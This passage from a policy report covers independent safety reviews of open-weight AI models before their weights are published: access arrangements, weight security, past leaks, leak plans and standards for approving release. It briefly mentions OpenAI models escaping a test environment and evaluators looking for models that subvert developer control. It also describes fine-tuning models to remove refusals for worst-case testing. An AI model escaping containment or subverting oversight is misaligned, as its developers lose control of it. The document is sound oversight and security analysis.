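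Only the developer's staff could copy the file directly, but a carelessly designed interface could still reveal the weights. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small part of the weights probably does little harm, whereas some of the model's internal calculations might let somebody reconstruct them. They suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and a third party settles the dispute. They also describe a proposal in which auditors build their tests on a mock model and the developer then runs those tests on the real one. Reviewers of an open-weight model could rehearse on one that is already public. The main drawback is the engineering time required, and a company that doesn't already sell fine-tuning might need longer to build the service than to complete the review.

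Reviewers can do more if they work on the developer's premises or on machines it supplies. They can write their own training code, study the model's internals and ask an engineer for help when something breaks. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. A reviewer on site might try to smuggle out a copy of the weights, but would have to do it on machines the developer controls. The developer has to pay for a supervised workspace, and both sides lose time to security checks and travel.

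Letting reviewers work on site also exposes the developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some training methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer that plans to publish its weights may worry more about losing its methods than its weights, because publishing the weights won't reveal the methods. It could reasonably keep reviewers away from unrelated projects. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk to this know-how than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

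A third party or a government could instead run a secure facility. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes rooms like the ones where intelligence agencies handle secrets. Visitors hand over their phones, the walls block sound and electromagnetic signals, and inspectors regularly look for hidden devices. Reviewers could run any test there without the developer watching. However, the weights would have to leave the company, so both the developer and the facility's operator could lose them.

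Such a facility would also need a lot of computing power. If an hour on one processor costs $2.50, a $1 million budget like the one OpenAI imagined for an attacker buys 400,000 hours. Using them in 20 days would take about 830 processors running continuously. Few reviewers have access to that many. A government could justify the expense more easily if many reviews shared the facility.

The riskiest arrangement is to send reviewers the weights. They can then privately run any test their equipment can handle, at little cost to the developer, but they have to pay for the security themselves. Anyone who administers their machines could copy the model without the developer noticing. Developers' own security is imperfect too, and *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

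Reviewers can do most of what a worst-case test requires through a good fine-tuning service, and nearly all the rest by working on site. Having a copy of the weights gives them more privacy and convenience but allows few additional tests, so they should rarely need to ask for one.

### Making the weights hard to copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to explain how AI companies could prevent theft of their models' weights. It describes 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND points out that most people who use a model never need to read the whole weights file. A developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that runs the model but won't release the file.

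RAND also expected the size of leading models, which can reach terabytes, to make copying easier to spot. Size offers less protection for smaller open models. The gpt-oss-120b file fits on a cheap memory stick, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit it in about nine minutes.

A limit on outgoing data can make even a small weights file slow to steal. Suppose reviewers may send 100 megabytes a day out of the secure network, enough for more than 15 million words of results. Someone who used the whole allowance to smuggle out gpt-oss-120b would have less than 5% of it after 30 days.

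The same limit might not stop a dangerous fine-tuned version. Some fine-tuning methods produce an add-on file that contains only the changes to the model and can be under 100 megabytes. The add-on is of little use without the original weights, but once the developer publishes those, anyone who has the add-on can recreate the dangerous version. Somebody therefore has to check every outgoing file, however small, and the reviewers must delete their altered copies and add-ons before publication. Deletion makes it harder to recheck a disputed result, so they should settle disputes first.

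The machines that hold the weights should be on a separate network with no internet connection. This also helps to contain the model, a concern after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026. The drawback is that reviewers can't test the model with live web search, which an attacker's model would probably have, as OpenAI's altered versions of gpt-oss did. Reviewers can copy a large collection of web pages onto the closed network, though it won't contain everything an attacker might find.

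Two-person approval stops anyone from exporting a file or changing the network settings alone. One approver could come from the developer and the other from the reviewers, so a thief would need an accomplice in the other organisation. Logs record who used the model and which files moved. They discourage theft and help investigators afterwards, but they can stop a theft in progress only if somebody is watching them. Background checks on reviewers can take weeks, so the developer should finish them before the review window opens.

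Encryption protects a stored file, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed part of the hardware, where they remain "completely invisible to the outside world", as Irregular puts it. This guards against a dishonest technician or a hacker who has broken into the server. It doesn't stop reviewers from misusing the access they've been given, so the export checks are still necessary.

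### Which security level is realistic?

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop: amateurs at level 1, professional criminals looking for easy targets at level 2, and organised crime groups and insiders at level 3. Level 4 should withstand routine hacking operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

Level 5 is still an aspiration. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national programme to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements, appeared only in 2026.

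Level 3 is a sensible goal for reviewing a model that might be dangerous, because a review mainly increases the number of insiders. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, also requires level 3 before a company builds a model that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. Reviewers can probably reach this level only by working inside a company or government system that already meets it. A small nonprofit that kept the weights in its own office would more plausibly reach level 2.

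Some models don't need this much protection. METR's template drops the security requirement for models weaker than an open-weight model already on the market. RAND likewise sees no value in guarding copies of a model after publication. But reviewers have to choose a security level before their tests show how dangerous the model is. When in doubt, they should start with strict security, since they can relax it later but can't recover stolen weights.

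### What governments and companies do now

According to Axios, the voluntary American framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. The framework covers only closed models, but this advice would suit open-weight models well because reviewers need to test the file that people will download.

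Anthropic has opened up further to outsiders, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff received company hardware and office space, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work.

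OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive. The four participating organisations are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment and includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

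The depth of access varies between the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can run some of their own tests. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

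Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. The criticism is fair, but a narrower arrangement could be enough for reviewing open weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for employee-level access partly because a model can cause harm inside a company long before release, when nobody has tested the final version. A reviewer deciding whether to publish weights is mostly concerned with the final version, because that is what attackers will get, so being free to fine-tune it matters more than attending the company's meetings.

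None of these arrangements was set up to review weights before publication. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and Anthropic's leading models are closed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations and marks those of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models "No company involvement". METR published its evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, weeks after the weights became available to download.

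The closest precedents are the reviews of gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned itself, and Inkling, which testers may only have prompted. The newer arrangements show that companies can let outsiders into sensitive systems, but nobody has publicly shown that these arrangements work for a full-access audit of a model before its weights are published.

### Keeping the reviewers independent

A developer that controls the building also controls who enters, what they see and what they take out. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. These powers have a security purpose, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic or hide an awkward result. Transluce has some protection because it can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board,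 which will receive the unredacted report.

METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, and Anthropic did neither. The new terms remove the veto but still allow redactions. METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

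METR could still share its main conclusions freely and explain how the redactions affected them. The case suggests that deeper access may not give the public more evidence, because reviewers who see more secrets have more to leave out. A review of open weights should need fewer redactions, since anyone can study the model after release. The developer could keep its training methods secret, and both it and the reviewers should withhold details that would help someone build a weapon.

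Some of OpenAI's terms would be unsuitable for such a review. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An open-weight model is also internal until its release, so the same rule would stop reviewers from warning the public while the developer could still withhold the weights. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

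Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a hosted model. With open weights, the developer should have to fix the problems and let reviewers test the fixes before publishing the model.

Reviewers also need to keep some of their material secret from the developer. If they run their tests on the developer's servers, the company may see the questions and train its next model to answer them. Full logs of the review add to this risk because they include every question. The data that reviewers use to fine-tune a model for biology may also be dangerous. The logs could record file movements and commands without the text of the questions, and confidential computing could in principle hide the tests from the developer as well as the weights from the reviewers.

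A simpler precaution is for the developer to finalize the weights before it sees the most important questions. The developer then can't train that model on them, though the reviewers will need new questions for the next model. Reviewers must also earn the developer's trust, because a reviewer that can keep a company's secrets is in a better position to ask for more access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain staff may see.

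### A 30-day plan for one model

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model the size of gpt-oss-120b that may match the best open models in biology and hacking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building an assessment around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. This developer might claim that an attacker with $1 million to spend on computing could not make the model seriously useful for making biological weapons or breaking into computer systems.

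The developer would host the review on its own premises, in a closed network that meets level 3. Before the window opens, it would vet six reviewers, agree the publication terms with them and set aside about 830 processors. The reviewers would rehearse their tests on a public model. The developer would then freeze the weights and give the reviewers a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any weight changes.

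| Days | Work | Access to the weights | What may leave the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Hosted tests of the normal model and of a version that doesn't refuse | Developer's staff only | Scores and checked transcripts |
| 4–17 | Fine-tuning for biology and hacking | Reviewers train copies through an interface that blocks downloads | Scores, after two people approve |
| 18–23 | Study of the model's internals, more training of the most dangerous versions, and tests with the reserved questions | Reviewers work in a supervised room | Scores, after two people approve |
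| 24–27 | Repeats of disputed tests, writing, and decisions on redactions | Reviewers, only to repeat a test | Draft report |
| 28–29 | Deletion of altered copies, add-on files and dangerous training data, then a check of the logs | One person from each side, working together | Record of the deletion |
| 30 | Delivery of the report to whoever decides on publication | Developer's staff only | Final report |

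The developer would pay for the computing, as OpenAI does for Transluce, but another funder would have to cover the reviewers' salaries so that the developer isn't paying for their conclusions. The total could be too much for a small company, which is a good reason to reserve the full plan for models that might be dangerous.

Twenty days of fine-tuning may not be enough. If the most dangerous version is still improving on day 23, the reviewers should say so in the report and ask for more time.

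The developer may also want to repair a fault during the window. This would change the fingerprint, and the reviewers would have to repeat the important tests on the new version. After publication, anyone who downloads the model can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the report to check that the developer published the weights the reviewers tested.

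## What happens if the weights leak during review?

No confirmed leak of a model's weights has come from an outside safety reviewer. But weights have leaked through researchers and customers that developers trusted, and the developers could do little once copies had spread.

### Three models that got out early

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model for researchers, on February 24, 2023. It offered the weights, case by case, to academics and to people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories. The weights leaked about a week later, when a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of them, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A torrent lets people pass a file directly between their computers, so there is no central copy to delete.

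Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It defended its practice of sharing models with researchers, and it appeared to be asking websites to remove copies on copyright grounds. At least one copy on GitHub, a site for sharing code, went offline, but Analytics India Magazine reported that the torrent still worked days after the leak.

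US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that June and called the leak predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an interface or in a restricted environment, so that nobody outside the company would have a copy of the weights.

On about January 28, 2024, an anonymous user posted a model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The leaked model was a compressed copy of an old one that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. Mensch didn't say how long the customer had had it, but it can't have been much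 more than four months, because Mistral finished the main training in late September 2023.

Mistral seemed to have no plans to remove the model, according to The Decoder, although in most early tests it did at least as well as the company's best open model. Mensch only suggested on Hugging Face that whoever posted it "might consider attribution". The files were still on miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page ten months later.

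The largest Llama 3.1 model reportedly leaked about a day before Meta released it on July 23, 2024, the date given in Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. Copies appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan, according to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, put the download at about 764 gigabytes and thought that the owner of a Hugging Face repository had not made it private in time. Nobody has established who the owner was.

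### How close reviewers have come to a leak

Of these three cases, LLaMA comes closest to a leak by a reviewer, because Meta wanted the recipients to help it evaluate and improve its models. But the recipients were not helping Meta decide whether to publish LLaMA, and Meta has not confirmed who leaked the weights.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 did not involve weights. On August 1, 2025, *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025) reported that deleted repositories and configuration files had revealed the name, size and design of gpt-oss. OpenAI launched the model four days later (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

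In April 2026, a small group on Discord gained access to Mythos, a hosted model that Anthropic had offered to only 40 companies because of its skill at hacking. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from an earlier data breach at another company to guess where the model was.

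A person who worked for an evaluator was involved, but the group could only use the model and never had the weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. Anthropic could still close the accounts or switch the model off. In June it switched off a later version, Mythos 5, after the US government imposed export limits. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) quoted a source who said the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access.

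An unconfirmed June 2026 report in Cyber Security News concerns safety testers more directly. It described an allegation that someone resold access to an unreleased Anthropic model within hours of approved testers receiving it. Buyers allegedly paid a China-based proxy service $16 per million input tokens. If this is true, a tester may have broken the rules almost immediately, though again the leak would not have involved the weights.

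The lack of a confirmed leak by a reviewer is only weakly reassuring, because developers have rarely given reviewers the weights of an unpublished model. If ten full-access audits had taken place without a leak, the chance of a leak could still be as high as 26% per audit, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance was below 1% would take about 300 audits without a leak.

### Why the verdict determines the cost

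If the reviewers would have approved the model, a leak mostly makes it public some days early. Defenders have less time to prepare, and the developer can't launch it as planned. The leaks of Llama 3.1 and the Mistral model were roughly like this. Meta was about to publish Llama 3.1, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly" anyway.

A leak does much more harm if the reviewers would have refused publication, because the weights become available anyway and the review no longer protects the public.

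Reviewers may also approve a model on condition that the developer repairs it before publication. If the weights leak before the repair, people get the flawed version.

The verdict on the original model also doesn't cover the versions that reviewers fine-tune for harm to test the worst case. If one of those leaks, attackers get a dangerous model without needing the skill or money to train it themselves. The leak could do serious damage even if the original was safe enough to publish, for instance because most attackers couldn't afford the fine-tuning.

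As far as anyone knows, past leaks have done modest harm. The senators wrote that people had used LLaMA to create Tinder profiles and automate conversations there. They also found that it would write a message asking for money while posing as the recipient's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. But LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so its leak is little evidence of what would happen if the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon leaked.

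### The arithmetic of sharing with several reviewers

As an invented example, suppose a developer sends the weights to five organisations, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking them. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95.1%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 4.9%.

The leaks might not be independent, because one hacker could use the same flaw to break into several organisations. That would barely affect the upper limit of the estimate, because the chance of at least one leak can't exceed 5%, the sum of the five separate chances, however the leaks are connected. The estimate depends much more on the 1% chance for each organisation and on the number of organisations. The table gives the chance of at least one leak for other invented values.

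| Organisations holding the weights | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 33.1% | 87.1% |

Anthropic let forty companies use Mythos. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. A developer should therefore count both the organisations and the individual people who could copy the weights.

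How much a 4.9% chance of a leak matters depends on what the developer would have done without a review. First suppose that developers would otherwise publish every model. Out of 100 models, reviewers refuse ten, all of which would have caused harm. On average, about 0.5 of those ten leak. If a leaked model does as much harm as a published one, leaks cause about 4.9% of the harm that publishing all ten would have caused. Reviewers still prevent the other 95%, so the risk of a leak is a poor reason to skip the review.

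The answer changes if the developer would otherwise have kept the model on its own servers, because sharing the weights with five organisations then creates a new 4.9% risk of a leak. The reviewers may still learn something useful about the hosted model, but there is no planned publication for them to prevent.

Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose a dangerous model has some chance of being published if nobody reviews it, and reviewers always recognise the danger and stop publication. Sharing the weights then lowers the total risk only if that chance is above 4.9%. If reviewers recognise only half of the dangerous models, the chance has to be above about 9%. It is far above either figure for a company that fully intends to publish, but may be lower for one that is only curious about publishing. Such a company should start with a kind of review that keeps the weights on its own servers.

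These sums assume the same chance of a leak for every model, but thieves presumably try harder to steal a dangerous model than a harmless one. If the chance rose to 10% per organisation for the most dangerous models, the chance that at least one of five organisations leaked a given model would be 41%. Refusals to publish would then fail most often for the most dangerous models.

### Do developers who plan to publish guard the weights less?

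A company that plans to publish its weights has less reason to guard them than one that keeps its model closed. The closed company sells access to something nobody else has, and a thief who copied the weights could destroy much of that business. If weights due for release next month leak, the company loses only some publicity and perhaps a few weeks' lead over its rivals.

The record fits this explanation without proving it. Somebody apparently left Llama 3.1 in a public repository, files prepared for its launch exposed details of gpt-oss, and Mistral was relaxed about its leak. But open developers also have to upload their weights to public websites, which is risky, so they would probably have more accidents than closed developers even if they were equally careful. Closed developers make mistakes too, as when Anthropic revealed that Mythos existed by leaving details about it in a publicly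 accessible database.

A review can correct for the weaker incentive by basing its security rules on what the model might be able to do, regardless of the developer's plans. A plan to publish shouldn't justify lighter security until the reviewers have agreed that publication is safe.

### When a leak becomes a reason to publish

After a leak, a developer can reasonably argue that it should publish the weights at once, because withholding them mainly hurts honest people. *Runaway LLaMA* points out that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. Researchers at Stanford University, for example, had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, but they held back their version's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

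Meta became more open after the LLaMA leak. In July 2023 it published the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version, and that letting many people test a model makes it safer. It didn't mention the leak, so outsiders can't tell whether the leak influenced the decision. The senators had complained that Meta seemed not to have meaningfully assessed LLaMA's risks. For Llama 2, Meta reported hiring outsiders to attack the fine-tuned versions.

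The argument for publishing is strongest when copies are already widely available, but an official release still makes a leaked model easier to use. After the release, cloud companies offer the model, programmers write tools for it, and people who would never use a torrent from 4chan download it from a familiar website. The leaked copy may also be worse than the original, as Mistral's compressed copy was. If only a few people have the weights, publishing them could do far more damage than the leak.

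It would also be a mistake to let a leak settle the matter, because other developers would learn that a leak can get a model approved. A company that expected a refusal could then avoid it by being careless with the weights or by arranging a leak that nobody could trace. An employee or reviewer who believed strongly in openness could overrule everyone else by uploading the weights.

A leak can also act as approval indirectly, because reviewers often compare a model with the strongest open model already in circulation. If the leaked copy counts as already in circulation, the official version adds almost no risk and passes easily. Under DeepSeek's tiers, for instance, a leak of one model could also make slightly weaker models easier to approve. Reviewers should leave a leaked model out of the comparison when they judge the company that lost it.

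### A leak plan

Before the review begins, the developer and the reviewers should agree on how to respond to a leak, because they will have little time to argue once one happens. The plan needs to cover how they would notice a leak and trace it, whom they would warn, and how the leak would affect the decision to publish.

If copies of the weights have to leave the developer, each recipient's copy should have its own hidden mark. Mistral had watermarked the copy it gave its customer. Analytics India Magazine reported that the LLaMA leaker had not removed a unique code meant for tracing leaks, and that Meta had taken no visible action in the first few days. A mark can discourage a reviewer who knows about it from leaking the weights, and it protects the other recipients from suspicion, but it can't undo a leak.

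The mark also has to survive changes to the file. Within days of the Mistral leak, people were sharing a version converted out of its compressed form. Such a conversion would remove a mark in the file's name or description, and fine-tuning might remove even one hidden in the weights. Because marked copies differ slightly from the file the developer intends to publish, the developer should record the digital fingerprint of every copy and check that the mark doesn't affect how the model behaves.

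Somebody should watch Hugging Face, GitHub, 4chan and the main torrent sites throughout the review. People noticed the Mistral model partly because it used the same prompt format as the company's other models. A developer can check more reliably whether a file is its model by comparing the weights. Watching public sites won't reveal a thief who keeps the file private, and the Discord group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg reported the breach, so the developer also needs to watch its own logs for unusual access and large transfers.

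If either side finds a leak, it should tell the other at once. The developer should suspend access to the remaining copies until it knows how the leak happened, and ask websites to take the files down within hours. Meta's attempts didn't stop LLaMA from spreading, but removal is more useful when only a few people have found the link. The developer can rely on its contract with the reviewers as well as on copyright, though the contract won't bind a stranger who downloads the file.

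Defenders need a warning at about the same time. Fortune (2026) reported after the Mythos breach that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. If reviewers have already used the model to find particular flaws, they should immediately tell the software's maintainers. The developer can also give the maintainers hosted access to the leaked model. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Similar access would help answer the complaint that a leak benefits only people who break the rules.

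If the model poses a biological danger, the warning should go to health agencies and companies that make DNA to order. It should describe what the model can do without saying where to find it. If few people know about the leak, a public announcement may have to wait a day or two, because the news would lead others to look for the file.

If the weights leak during review, the reviewers should still finish their work. The developer still may not publish the weights until the review is over, because a leak does not count as approval. If the reviewers find no serious danger, the developer can release the model after only a short delay. If they find one, the official release should stay blocked, and the developer and the authorities will know that the leak justifies a much greater effort to remove copies and protect likely targets.

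In rare cases, a dangerous model may have spread so widely that publishing it would help defenders more than attackers. Whoever decides on publication should be free to reach that conclusion, but only after considering whether hosted access would give defenders most of the same help. The developer should have to show that it followed the agreed security rules, and it should not profit from the early release if it didn't.

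## What should have to be true before weights are published?

After testing a model, reviewers know roughly what an attacker could do with it, but they still need a standard for deciding whether that is too dangerous. They could compare the model with open models people can already download, or with the best closed models. They could also set a level of danger that no published model may come near, or ask whether the people who would have to deal with misuse are ready for it.

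Reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same model depending on which of these standards they use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers fine-tune a model to help with biological weapons and test it on a 100-point scale, where 70 means the model can seriously help a novice. The model scores 62. On the same test, the best open model scores 60 and the best closed model, with its safeguards off, scores 80. Attackers may later get more help from the model than the reviewers did, so the fixed standard includes a safety margin of 10 points.

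| Standard | How the model does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adds no more than 5% to the best open model | 62 is about 3% above 60 | Publish |
| Stays well behind the best closed model | 62 is about 23% below 80 | Publish after a lighter review |
| Scores at least 10 points below the danger level | 62 is above the limit of 60 | Refuse |
| Defenders are ready | Some companies that make DNA to order don't check what customers want it for | Wait |

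The 5% allowance can be stricter than the fixed limit. If the best open model scored 30 and a new one scored 39, the allowance would block the new model even though it would be far from dangerous.

### Measuring what a release adds

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. To apply it to spear-phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive email to one particular person, the analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The next two steps are to find out how much spear-phishing happens without open models and how well existing defences stop it. Email filters, for instance, can catch a deceptive message whether a person or a model wrote it.

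In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. Showing that a model can write a convincing email is weak evidence if criminals already write such emails and filters already catch them. The analyst then considers how defences could adapt, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the result.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to quantify marginal risk. Analysts first estimate the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert advice, and then how much the models add. As an invented example, suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.2% a year. A model that raised each group's chance by 50% would raise that to about 0.3%, so its marginal risk would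 be about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, the situation with which the analyst compares the release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. A model can add a great deal of risk relative to the first baseline and none relative to the second, yet developers don't consistently specify which one they use. Kapoor and colleagues also allow a comparison between publishing a model and only hosting it. This is the most direct comparison for a developer choosing between the two, provided the analyst checks how well the hosted model's safeguards work.

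Even a model that is no more capable than existing ones can add some risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines safety policies that let companies relax their safeguards if a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. The paper argues that this leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Switching might not be easy if, for example, a new open model ran on much cheaper hardware than its rivals. Accidental harm, such as harm from bad health advice, instead grows with the number of people who use a faulty model.

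### How small additions build up

Suppose a reviewer approves any model that scores no more than 5% above the best open model on some measure of risk, and each release scores the full 5% higher. If the score starts at 100, the first release raises it to 105, the second to 110.25, and the tenth to 100 × 1.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 163. If serious danger began at 150, the ninth release would exceed that level, and the reviewer would approve it because it was only 5% worse than the eighth.

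Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that risk can compound in this way even if each release seems acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to decide on an open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. Competition can make the problem worse, since the least careful company sets the baseline for everyone else. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

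They also give an analogy from law. Someone works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each company can truthfully say that its precautions would not have saved the worker, but some courts would still hold every company liable. Meta's 2025 safety framework allows a similar excuse, because it treats a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that neither of two equally dangerous models would count as critically dangerous, because an attacker who couldn't get one could use the other.

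Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the 5% example leaves out the fifth step of the method, in which defences adapt. If better defences removed 4% of the risk after each release, ten releases would together raise it by only about 8%. This reply is good where defences improve about as fast as models do, which is more plausible for email filters than for vaccines.

Another reply is that withholding one model does nothing about the others already in circulation. Thinking Machines could reasonably argue this about Inkling, because defenders already had to deal with open models at least as strong. Williams and colleagues themselves consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate.

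The compounding happens because the baseline moves after each release. A reviewer can prevent it by comparing every model with the open models available on one fixed date and limiting the total increase since then. An allowance of zero, which lets a new model match the best open one but not exceed it, doesn't compound either. Measurement errors could still let the level rise gradually, so the reviewer should require a result that is clearly no higher than the best open model's.

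### Distance from the best closed models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in 2026, bases the scrutiny a release needs on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well behind them needs only a simplified evaluation.

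This is a sensible way to divide reviewers' time. If a model is well behind the leading closed models, the developers of those models have already seen how people try to misuse similar abilities. Reviewers have no such experience to draw on when a model is ahead of all others.

Trailing the best closed models is a poor reason to approve an open model's release, though. If a closed developer trains a stronger model, every open model falls further behind without becoming any less dangerous. Closed models also run behind filters and monitoring, which limit what an attacker can do with them. An open model that is 20% weaker than a closed one could therefore help an attacker more in practice.

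### A fixed limit with a safety margin

A fixed limit can state how much risk is acceptable or what a model must not be able to do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call the first a risk threshold and the second a capability threshold. Other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

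Estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to apply such figures directly. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to help set a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on that threshold. In the example of the 20 groups, suppose society would accept no more than 0.1 percentage points of added risk a year. The capability threshold would then be the point at which a model raises each group's chance of success by half. Reviewers would still have to work out which test score corresponds to that much help, which is probably the least certain part of the calculation.

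Companies often don't decide how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, whereas established risk standards call for an explicit method of deciding what is tolerable. A company can therefore measure carefully whether its model has crossed a threshold without ever justifying that threshold. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), however, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must set clear, measurable thresholds for each risk and explain how these guide their decisions.

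The safety margin should reflect how much more capability attackers may eventually get out of the weights than reviewers did. Reviewers could estimate this by retesting year-old open models with the latest methods and measuring how far the scores have risen. If scores typically rise by 6 points and occasionally by 10, a margin of 10 points is easier to defend than an arbitrary number. The estimate would need regular updates, because a new fine-tuning method could make past gains a poor guide to future ones.

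Once one developer has published a model above a fixed limit, blocking a similar model is a large loss to its developer and users and may protect very few people. The limit therefore needs an exception for models that add nothing to what is already public, and even a small addition should disqualify a model.

### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI combines several of these ideas, judging each release on four dimensions:

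- **Deployment environment** covers where and how people use the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source** covers who or what might cause harm, from criminals to human error.
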